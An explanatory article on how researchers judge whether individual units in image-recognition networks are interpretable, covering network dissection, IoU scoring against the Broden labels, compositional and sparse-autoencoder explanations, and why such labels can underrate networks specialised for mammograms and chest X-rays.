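# Evaluating whether individual units in specialised neural networks are interpretable

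## What a unit is and what it means to call one interpretable

An image-recognition network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns the pixel values of a picture into an output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a kitchen or that a mammogram shows a tumour. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that chain, often millions of them, until the outputs agree with the labels people have attached to example images. No one decides in advance what the intermediate values should stand for, so the network can be accurate while they remain obscure. Some of them still track things a person can name, such as a wheel, a dog's head or a patch of grass. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to count these values and measure how well they match the things they track.

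Most of this work has used networks for everyday photographs and labels that suit them. Networks for mammograms or chest X-rays are harder to examine this way. A radiologist may recognise what part of such a network responds to, even though a list of household objects has no word for it. A low interpretability score may therefore reflect the network or only the vocabulary, and telling these apart requires knowing what the score measures.

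### Layers, units and activation maps

Most of the early studies examined convolutional neural networks. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a primer for radiologists, describes the central operation. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned numbers, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum passes through an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

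Take an image of five by five pixels, dark (0) in its two left columns and bright (1) in the other three, and a three-by-three kernel whose rows all read −1, 0, 1. The kernel fits into the image at nine positions and produces nine sums:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}
\;\text{with kernel}\;
\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}
\;\text{gives}\;
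\begin{bmatrix}3&3&0\\3&3&0\\3&3&0\end{bmatrix}
$$

The values are high where brightness rises from left to right and zero where the image is flat. On the mirror image the sums are zero or negative, so ReLU sets them all to zero. In these two pictures, the kernel therefore responds only to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right.

The grid of nine values is an activation map. A layer applies many kernels and so produces many maps, one per channel. Each channel counts as one unit. More generally, a unit is any part of a network that yields a single number, either one channel at one position or one neuron in the later layers that have no spatial grid. A unit "fires" where its value is high.

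The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can influence one of its values. In the example it is three by three pixels. If a second layer with a kernel of the same size were placed on top of the three-by-three map, its output would depend on all 25 pixels. Fields therefore grow with depth, and early layers tend to respond to edges and colours while later ones respond to larger and more complex patterns. In practice, the region that affects a unit is smaller than the architecture allows. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered a small patch of an image at each of about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much each unit's response changed. In the deepest layer they measured, the field could be 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged about 72. The activation map in that layer had only six by six cells, so any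 statement about where such a unit fires is coarse.

### Object detectors that nobody trained

This line of research began with the same study, in which Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of identical design. One was trained on 1.3 million photographs to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, and the other on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. The scene network's labels were words such as "bedroom" or "street", which did not indicate where in the picture a bed or a car might be.

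Zhou and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to identify what the units responded to. Workers looked at the 60 images on which a unit responded most strongly, with only the firing region visible. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the name in one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the name. In the scene network's last pooling layer, which shrinks each map by keeping the largest value in each small block, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp. Another 115 of the layer's 256 units matched no object.

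In the scene network, the number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of labelled scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the best clue for telling one scene from another. The object network, whose training set contains many animals, had 15 units for dogs. This suggests that units tend to detect what is useful for the task, which would explain the units for buildings and lamps. If that holds outside everyday photographs, a network for mammograms should develop units for whatever separates one mammogram from another, and an online worker may well have no name for those features.

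### Fine-tuning and specialised networks

Labelled medical images are scarce because labelling takes radiologists' time, so developers usually begin with a network already trained on a very large general collection. This first stage is called pretraining, and the usual collection is ImageNet, which has roughly 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Yamashita and colleagues distinguish two ways to continue. In fixed feature extraction, the developer replaces only the final layers and leaves every kernel unchanged. This is uncommon for medical images because they differ too much from ImageNet photographs. In fine-tuning, the developer also continues training some or all of the kernels on the new images. Developers often freeze the earliest layers, because the edges these layers detect are useful for all kinds of images.

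A specialised network is one trained or fine-tuned for a narrow domain, such as mammograms, chest X-rays or faces. After fine-tuning, some units may keep their old concepts while others take on new ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tracked individual units through this process. It named them using network dissection, an automatic method from Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017) that compares where a unit fires with where a labelled concept appears. When a network trained on ImageNet objects was fine-tuned on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Unit 15 switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two other dog units switched to horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pasture and corral. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar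 shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours, so the new concept often looked like the old one even when the two had nothing else in common.

That experiment used everyday photographs for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Moving from photographs to X-rays is a bigger change, so the share of units that survive could be quite different. Still, the experiment suggests that some units in a fine-tuned medical network are left over from pretraining, and that we can't assume a name given to a unit before fine-tuning still applies afterwards.

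### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Studies use the word "interpretable" for at least three properties of a unit, and they are worth keeping apart by name.

*Concept match* is agreement between a unit's responses and the labels for a named concept. Bau and colleagues define interpretability this way, as alignment with a set of human-labelled concepts. The definition therefore depends on the set, and they note that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept missing from theirs.

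*Predictability* is a person's ability to say, after seeing examples, when or where the unit will fire next. It doesn't require a list of concepts, or even a word for what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) separately test whether people can point to where a unit fires in a new image and whether they can describe what it responds to. People may be able to do one without the other. They also criticise network dissection for treating concept match as interpretability itself.

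*Causal role* is the unit's effect on the output. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. In his example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network without it fails at sums it could do before.

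The answers can differ for the same unit. Suppose that unit 87, in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies mammograms as "benign" or "suspicious", fires on clusters of tiny white specks. A radiologist would recognise these as calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. When a researcher compares the unit with a list of scenes, household objects and textures, the closest match is a dotted texture, but it is a poor one. With a list of mammographic findings, the same responses match "calcifications" well. After looking at nine images on which the unit fires, a radiologist can point to the right spot on a tenth, and so can a layperson, since white specks are easy to see. But switching the unit off doesn't change the network's classifications, because a dozen other units carry the same information.

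Unit 87 therefore matches a concept from one list but none from the other, it is predictable, and by this test it has no causal role of its own. A study that reported only one of these results would be accurate but would mislead a reader who took "interpretable" in another sense. The gap between being predictable and having a causal role is the easiest to overlook. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a network that classifies aircraft, notes that a coherent set of top-activating images may not establish any influence on the output.

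### Four choices behind a score

A score for concept match or predictability compares two lists of numbers: how strongly the unit responds to each item, and how strongly the concept is present in that item. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) fitted 19 published studies into this scheme and found that they differ in four ways.

Interpreting a unit starts with choosing probe images that could contain what it detects. If a unit detects calcifications but the probe images show only kitchens and streets, whatever activates it most in them will look like its meaning. The images used to test a name should also differ from those that suggested it.

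The concept labels may come from existing annotations, human raters, the output of another model, or the prompts used to generate the images.

The third choice is whether to measure a unit's responses per pixel or per image. A unit that fires on the leash in every photograph of a dog, and in no other photographs, would match "dog" perfectly per image but hardly at all per pixel.

The last choice is the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate its effect with a unit that fires on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right name for this unit is therefore "pet".

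| Proposed name | Share of firing images that show the concept | Share of concept images on which the unit fires | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The figures in the first column cannot separate "pet" from the overly general "animal". Those in the second cannot separate "pet" from the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fire the unit and show the concept by the number that do either:

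$$
\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{fires} \cap \text{concept}|}{|\text{fires} \cup \text{concept}|}
$$

Only "pet" reaches 1 on it. The 2014 Mechanical Turk study used the measure in the first column, so its 60% figure counts units whose most strongly activating images share a theme. It doesn't measure how often the theme appears without the unit firing.

### Polysemantic units, directions and sparse-autoencoder features

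Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, a network for photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a hidden common factor because images generated to excite the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns. If a unit fires equally often on three things that never overlap, its IoU with any one of them cannot exceed one third, however reliably it detects all three. A low score may therefore come from a polysemantic unit as well as from a missing label.

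*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines polysemanticity more strictly, also requiring that intervening on the unit change the network's behaviour for each of the concepts. Top-activating images alone cannot show that a unit is polysemantic in this sense.

A common explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units. If so, it makes sense to examine directions, which are weighted sums of the units in a layer. Suppose unit A fires on cats and cars, and unit B fires equally strongly on cars and boats. The difference A − B is positive for cats, zero for cars and negative for boats, so a positive value picks out cats, which neither unit does alone. Like a unit, a direction gives a single number for each input, so Oikarinen and colleagues count it as a unit.

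Even so, single units can match concepts far better than random directions do. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer in a scene network with randomly rotated combinations of them, the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%, although the information available to the rest of the network stayed the same. The experiment did not test carefully chosen directions. Freiesleben, who finds the evidence for concepts in single units weak, argues for more attention to representations spread over many units.

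Sparse autoencoders are now a standard way to choose the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train on the responses of one layer in the first. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual form. An encoder turns the layer's responses **h** into a much longer list **z**, and a decoder rebuilds the responses from that list:

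$$
z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b})\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i
$$

Here $z_i$ is one entry of **z**, $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the learned weights that belong to that entry, and **b** and **c** are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$
\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1
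$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt responses. The second penalises the total size of the entries in **z**, which pushes most of them to zero on any input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of **z** is a sparse-autoencoder feature. Colin and colleagues used a variant that directly limits the number of active entries to 38 per image patch. They obtained 7,680 features from most of the networks they studied, ten for every original unit.

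Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one thing. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, but it has no term for meaning, so it does not require this. As with a neuron or a channel, researchers still have to test whether a given feature matches a concept, whether a person can predict when it activates, and whether it affects the output.

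## How network dissection scores a unit against labelled images

In the 2014 study, people had to look at each unit's images and name what they saw. That is feasible for a layer of 256 units but not for newer networks with many thousands. Network dissection instead uses images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. It treats each unit as a crude detector for one concept and scores it by how well the pixels where the unit fires overlap with the pixels labelled with that concept.

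### The images and their labels

Bau and colleagues assembled the labelled collection, called Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". They merged five existing collections and used a program to label every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Source | Average number of images per concept | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | generated automatically | 59,250 | 11 |
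| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |

The stated total is 1,197 concepts, but the rows add up to 1,376, possibly because some words, such as "door", can name both an object and a part.

Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general terms, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only labels with at least ten images.

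### From activation map to score

The procedure begins by running every Broden image through the network and recording the activation map of each convolutional unit. The network needs no further training for this. For each unit $k$, the researcher pools the values from all positions in all images and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

$$
P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005
$$

Each unit needs its own threshold because activation scales differ between units. An activation of 5 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another.

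An activation map is much coarser than the image, so the researcher enlarges it to the size of the label mask. Each original value is placed at the centre of its receptive field, and bilinear interpolation fills in the other pixels with weighted averages of the nearest original values. Pixels at or above the threshold become 1 and all others become 0. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ showing where in image $x$ the unit activates most strongly.

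The labels for a concept $c$ form a mask of the same kind, $L_c(x)$. The score compares the two across the whole dataset:

$$
\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}
$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a region. The formula sums over images before dividing, so it gives one score for the dataset rather than an average of per-image scores. If the unit fires on an image where the concept is absent, the denominator grows and the score falls. The sums leave out every image that has no label in the concept's category, because a photograph from the texture collection, for example, might contain an unlabelled lamp, and a lamp unit should not be penalised for firing on it.

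Suppose the images that count for "lamp" contain 1,000,000 pixels. A unit's mask covers 5,000 of them, lamps cover 20,000, and the two regions share 3,000. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, so

$$
\text{IoU} = \frac{3{,}000}{22{,}000} \approx 0.136
$$

Here 60% of the mask lies on lamps, but the mask covers only 15% of the lamp pixels. If the mask were scattered at random, about 2% of it, or 100 pixels, would land on lamps, giving an IoU of 100/24,900, or 0.004.

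The researcher repeats the comparison for every concept and keeps the one with the highest IoU as the unit's label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector. In the example, an overlap of about 960 pixels, or 19% of the mask, would be enough. A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its detectors, which Bau and colleagues call unique detectors, so ten lamp units add only one to the count.

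Bau and colleagues' project page shows 30 real units, chosen as good matches for five objects, from three networks trained on scenes. The units' IoUs range from 0.058 to 0.293, with a median of about 0.14, so the lamp unit would be typical of this selection.

The researchers chose both cutoffs, and other values change the results. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the study, tests thresholds between 0.25% and 4%. At looser thresholds, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. One unit responded to horses and another to paintings, but at a loose enough threshold the best label for both was "brown". A threshold tighter than 0.5% identified fewer objects. The 0.5% threshold therefore favours specific concepts over general ones. The team reports that changing the 0.04 cutoff affects how many units count as detectors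 but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

### Whether people accept the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, which they had trained to recognise scenes. They already had short descriptions of its units from Mechanical Turk workers. New raters first judged whether each description was valid, and Bau and colleagues kept only the units with a valid description. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 images with the regions where the unit fired highlighted, together with a word or phrase, and voted on whether the word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection, and the raters did not know which.

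| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst at conv1, where Broden's colours and textures suited only a minority of the units. By conv5, the gap between raters' acceptance of automatic and human labels had narrowed to 20 points, though it varied by type of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones for object units, but 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones for texture units. The automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for scene units, at 86% against 81%, although there were only 21 such units. Some disagreements were more about wording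 than substance. For example, where people saw "horizontal lines", the best Broden match was "crosswalk".

This is a favourable test, because it leaves out the 62 conv5 units that people could not describe. Like the 2014 study, it also covers only the images on which a unit responds most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that such a check cannot show whether the name fits the unit's weaker responses. The acceptance rates therefore support the names more than the IoU values.

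### The rotation test

A unit's label would mean little if a random mixture of units earned one just as easily. Earlier researchers had reported that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations. The 80% drop in matched concepts after a random rotation is Bau and colleagues' evidence against this. For that test, they treated the 256 responses of AlexNet's conv5 as a vector $f(x)$ and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each entry of the new vector $r = Qf(x)$ is a weighted sum of all 256 units. The transpose of a rotation matrix undoes the rotation, so the remaining layers, $g$, can still produce the original output:

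$$
g(Q^{T}r) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))
$$

The rotated layer can therefore support exactly the same classifications, even though it has far fewer unique detectors. Among partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number of unique detectors more.

The formula proves that rotation preserves the information, but not that a network could learn to use the rotated form. For the extended version of the paper, the team froze the layers up to conv5 and retrained the rest. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original responses and to 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the rotation made little difference to accuracy. The team also repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

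Some of the random mixtures still looked convincing. One mixture's top-activating images all seemed to show heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. This is a reason not to judge a unit by its few strongest images alone.

The experiment also shows that a network with few detectors may still have learned the concepts, since the rotated layer has few detectors even though it carries the same information as the original layer.

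### Which networks have more detectors

Bau and colleagues then compared networks, mostly at the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The extended version adds DenseNet, which came second. Deeper designs tended to have more unique detectors, but the team acknowledges that the count also tends to be higher in layers with more units. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first.

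When the team tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts had a detector, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. The team suggests that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that no more are useful for recognising scenes.

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. Bau and colleagues' explanation is that a scene such as a kitchen contains many objects, so a network that must recognise kitchens benefits from detecting several of them. Some of the difference may also come from Broden's labels. Oikarinen and colleagues found that methods based on Broden described the later units of ImageNet networks relatively poorly, and they suspect this is because Broden lacks the animal species these units detect.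 They add that the same methods might do better on scene networks, which suit Broden's labels.

The training task also mattered. In self-supervised training, the labels come from the data itself, for example when a network has to reassemble a shuffled picture or restore the colours of a grey one. Networks trained this way had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on labelled scenes or objects. Their detectors often suited the task. A network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had some units that detected people and cars. A network that learned to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input.

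Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained an AlexNet scene network. Three runs from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses during training, considerably reduced the number of unique detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the layer, which would have an effect like that of the random rotations.

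When the team trained simple classifiers on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions, layers with more object detectors tended to give better results. But the best layer came from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes. The number of Broden concepts a network detects is therefore a poor guide to whether it suits a particular new task.

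### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben considers these results weaker than they appear. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which he reads as a 30% match between the unit and the human concept. The cutoff for counting a unit as a detector is far lower, and he finds no explanation for it. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass even that cutoff. Only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". He adds that overlap cannot establish that a unit has a causal role, which researchers later tried to test with ablation experiments.

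Reading IoU as a percentage match understates the overlap. If a mask and a concept each cover 5,000 pixels and share 2,300 of them, almost half of each region lies inside the other, but the IoU is only 0.3. The 0.5% threshold also keeps the mask small, so a unit can't score high on a concept that covers much of the dataset.

His argument about the cutoff is stronger. An IoU of 0.04 is well above chance in the lamp example, where a random mask would score 0.004, but a unit that only just reached it would have 81% of its mask on something other than lamps. "Detector" is a generous word for such a unit. The stable rankings justify using the cutoff to compare networks, but not to claim that a certain share of a network's units are interpretable.

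The extended version gives several reasons why an understandable unit might score below the cutoff. Its concept may be absent from Broden, or much more specific than any label there, such as the leg of a wooden stool. The enlarged activation map may be misaligned by a few pixels. Several units may also represent a concept jointly, so that none scores well alone. This last possibility supports Freiesleben's position as much as it defends the method, since his main claim is that networks do not keep human concepts in single units.

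Three quarters of the concepts lack a unit, which is less surprising because a network trained to recognise scenes doesn't need all 1,197. But network dissection can't distinguish a concept the network never learned from one it spread over many units.

The 37 airplane units could be redundant, or could respond to different views and kinds of aircraft that share one Broden label. The extended version notes that detectors for the same object respond to different appearances of it, even within one network. Counting unique detectors at least stops such groups from inflating a layer's score.

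These replies leave a narrower claim than the one Freiesleben attacks. Some single units match human concepts far better than random directions do, though the match is usually loose. Bau and colleagues did not expect every unit to match a concept closely, because they assume that inner layers partly spread their concepts over several units.

### Formulas in place of single labels

A unit can also match a label loosely because one word is too simple to describe it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the IoU but allowed labels to be logical formulas. One unit best matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which covers pixels labelled "water" or "river" that are not also labelled "blue".

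Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts and three ways of connecting them (OR, AND, AND NOT), which give about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. That is too many to score them all, so they used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these by one concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best of the resulting formulas, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

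They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and one of ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, so the label "bullring" was misleading.

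Longer formulas raise the IoU partly by construction. The search can always keep the shorter formula, so a higher maximum length cannot lower the best score, and small gains are easy to find. In the lamp example, adding "OR window" would raise the IoU if the mask covered more than 12% of the window pixels and no pixel was both lamp and window. The score could therefore rise even if the unit fired on windows too rarely to be a good window detector.

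Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 31% of them were polysemantic and that the other 69%, or 88 units, had learned a meaningful combination:

- In 50 units, the words in the formula were related, for example all to do with towers or bathrooms.
- In 28 units, the images had a visible theme but the words did not. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.
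- In 10 units, the formula narrowed a concept, as in the example of water that is not blue.

The vertical rails example shows that a formula can fit a unit without naming what the unit detects. A reader who saw only the three words might well call the unit polysemantic.

In the scene network, accuracy was somewhat higher on inputs where well-explained units fired (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas ran the same analysis on a language network that judged whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and there accuracy was lower when well-explained units fired (a correlation of −0.60). The units in the language network that short formulas explained best responded to shortcuts, such as the presence of the word "sleeping".

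Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a low-scoring partial formula may lead to a high-scoring combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. It separates pixels with one label from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, it can calculate the effect of each connective exactly: OR adds the two regions, AND removes both, and AND NOT leaves the original region unchanged. The effect is uncertain only for pixels with several labels, so the search calculates the best and worst possible outcomes for these. It can then discard whole families of formulas that could not score higher than the best one found so far. Where concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. The best formula is the one with the highest IoU, which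 is not necessarily the description a person would find most helpful.

### Looking beyond the strongest responses

All of these labels describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the search to the rest. They clustered each unit's non-zero values into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and looked for the best three-concept formula for each range.

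Their average IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for ordinary compositional explanations and 0.05 for network dissection on the same ResNet-18 layer. Most of the gain came from the weakest responses, with the average falling step by step from 0.27 in the lowest range to 0.09 in the highest. In the lowest range, the formulas were often lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues found formulas of this kind in every range of an untrained network, so they treat such formulas as defaults that fit random responses. They counted these labels in 93% of the lowest ranges, 1% of the middle ranges and none of the two highest. The highest IoUs in the study therefore belong to responses that probably have no specific meaning.

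The middle ranges were more informative. One unit responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings as its response grew stronger. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that only about 15% responded to related concepts in all five ranges, although they caution that such judgements are subjective.

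*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a test in which masking the strongest responses changed the network's predictions about as much as masking weaker ranges of responses did. This is evidence that a label for the top 0.5% of responses describes only part of what a unit contributes, though the ranges may differ in how much of an image they cover.

More elaborate labels have so far brought only modest gains in describing a unit's whole behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different explanations predicted the responses of units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using an image-text model to judge which images fitted each explanation. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.12 for network dissection, 0.14 for compositional explanations, and 0.10 or 0.15 for the clustered version, depending on the length of the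 explanation. All three methods draw on Broden's vocabulary, and a formula can only combine words already in it.

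## Why labels for scenes and objects can underrate a specialised network

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit can score badly simply because Broden has no label for the concept it detects. This may affect some units in a network trained on everyday scenes, and nearly all units in a network trained on mammograms.

A unit may score poorly because the label set has no word for its concept, but also because the concept covers too much or too little of the images for IoU to register it, never appears in the probe images, or has no outline to compare with a mask. The remedy depends on the cause, and some units are hard to understand whatever labels are available.

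### Missing concepts and wrong names

Some concepts are missing from Broden because they are hard to put into words. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives "the corner of a room" as an example. Others, such as mammographic findings, are missing because Broden's images are everyday photographs.

When a unit isn't matched to the right label and no other label fits well enough, the unit isn't counted, and the layer looks less interpretable than it is. If the unit's overlap with a similar-looking concept exceeds 0.04, it is counted under the wrong name. For example, a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" was labelled a "crosswalk" unit. Similarly, a mammogram unit for calcifications could be counted as a detector for a dotted texture, and the layer's score would not reveal the mistake.

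Network dissection can choose an odd name even when the vocabulary has a closer match to the human description. It labelled another unit in the same layer with the texture "chequered", although people described the unit as "windows" and Broden has a label for window panes. The unit may respond to grids in general, in which case the human description is too narrow.

The first layer of AlexNet offers better evidence that the labels can be at fault. In the human check, raters judged only units that people could already describe, yet they rejected most of the automatic labels for this layer. They accepted 92% of the human descriptions and 44% of the automatic labels for the 36 colour units, and 68% and 26% for the 19 texture units. Broden's colour labels are single plain colours, so none fits well when a unit responds to, say, the border between an orange area and a blue one. This was an ordinary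 scene network, so the problem can arise even on the kind of photograph Broden contains.

### How size limits IoU

IoU also depends on how much of the images a concept covers. Suppose that a unit's mask covers a share $q$ of all pixels and the concept covers a share $p$. The area they have in common cannot be larger than the smaller region, and the area they cover together cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

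$$
\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}
$$

Network dissection keeps the top 0.5% of each unit's values, so $q$ is about 0.005. To exceed the cutoff of 0.04, the concept must satisfy

$$
0.04 \times 0.005 < p < \frac{0.005}{0.04}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 0.0002 < p < 0.125
$$

If the concept covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels, the unit fails even when its mask is in exactly the right place.

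Both failures are easy to produce with medical images. If the lungs fill 30% of every chest X-ray in the probe set, a unit that fires only inside the lungs can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.3, or 0.017. If the probe set instead contains mammograms of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, each with a cluster of ten microcalcifications of 25 pixels each, the cluster occupies 250 of 12 million pixels, but the unit's mask has to cover 60,000 pixels per image on average. Even if the mask includes every speck, the IoU is only 250/60,000, or 0.004. If only one mammogram in ten has such a cluster, the limit drops to 0.0004, because $p$ is a share of all the pixels counted, so a rare concept lowers it just as a small one does.

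A different activation threshold would move the permitted range, but the upper end would still be 625 times the lower one, because the cutoff of 0.04 applies at both ends. With the top 1% of values, for example, the range runs from 0.0004 to 0.25. The lungs in this example cover more than 14,000 times as much of an image as the calcifications, so no single threshold can bring both within the range.

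Cropping the images helps with small findings. In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, Lu and Perer (2022) trained a network on mammogram patches of 512 by 512 pixels, because whole mammograms are hard to fit into a graphics card's memory. A cluster of 250 pixels would cover about 0.1% of such a patch, which raises the limit to 0.19 if every patch contains one. But the activation map is still coarse. Each value in the last convolutional layer of their VGG16 network corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and a speck of 25 pixels fills only a tenth of that block.

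These limits assume that the threshold and the IoU are computed on the same images. Network dissection computes the threshold on every image, but the IoU only on images with a label in the concept's category. The formula still holds if $p$ and $q$ are shares of the pixels that count towards the IoU.

A researcher could go further and count only images that contain the concept. This removes the lower size limit, but it also removes the penalty for firing on images without the concept. If one mammogram in ten has calcifications, a unit could cover exactly the specks in that image and fire on unrelated tissue in the other nine. Its IoU would be 1, even though almost all of its mask is a false alarm.

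For a large concept, including images without it in the probe set can raise the limit on IoU. Suppose one image in ten is a chest X-ray and a unit fires only on lungs. Its whole mask then falls on the X-rays and covers 5% of their pixels instead of 0.5%. If the IoU counts only the X-rays, the limit rises from 0.017 to 0.17. A unit that would fail on a probe set of only chest X-rays could therefore pass on a mixed one.

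### When the probe images don't show the concept

Network dissection sets each unit's threshold from the unit's own responses, so even a unit that barely responds gets a mask. Suppose a unit that detects calcifications reaches 20 on mammograms, but only 0.5% of its values on Broden's photographs exceed 1.5. Its threshold becomes 1.5, and its mask outlines whatever weakly activated it, perhaps gravel or a string of lights. The resulting label describes these weak responses to unfamiliar images and has little to do with the unit's role in its own network.

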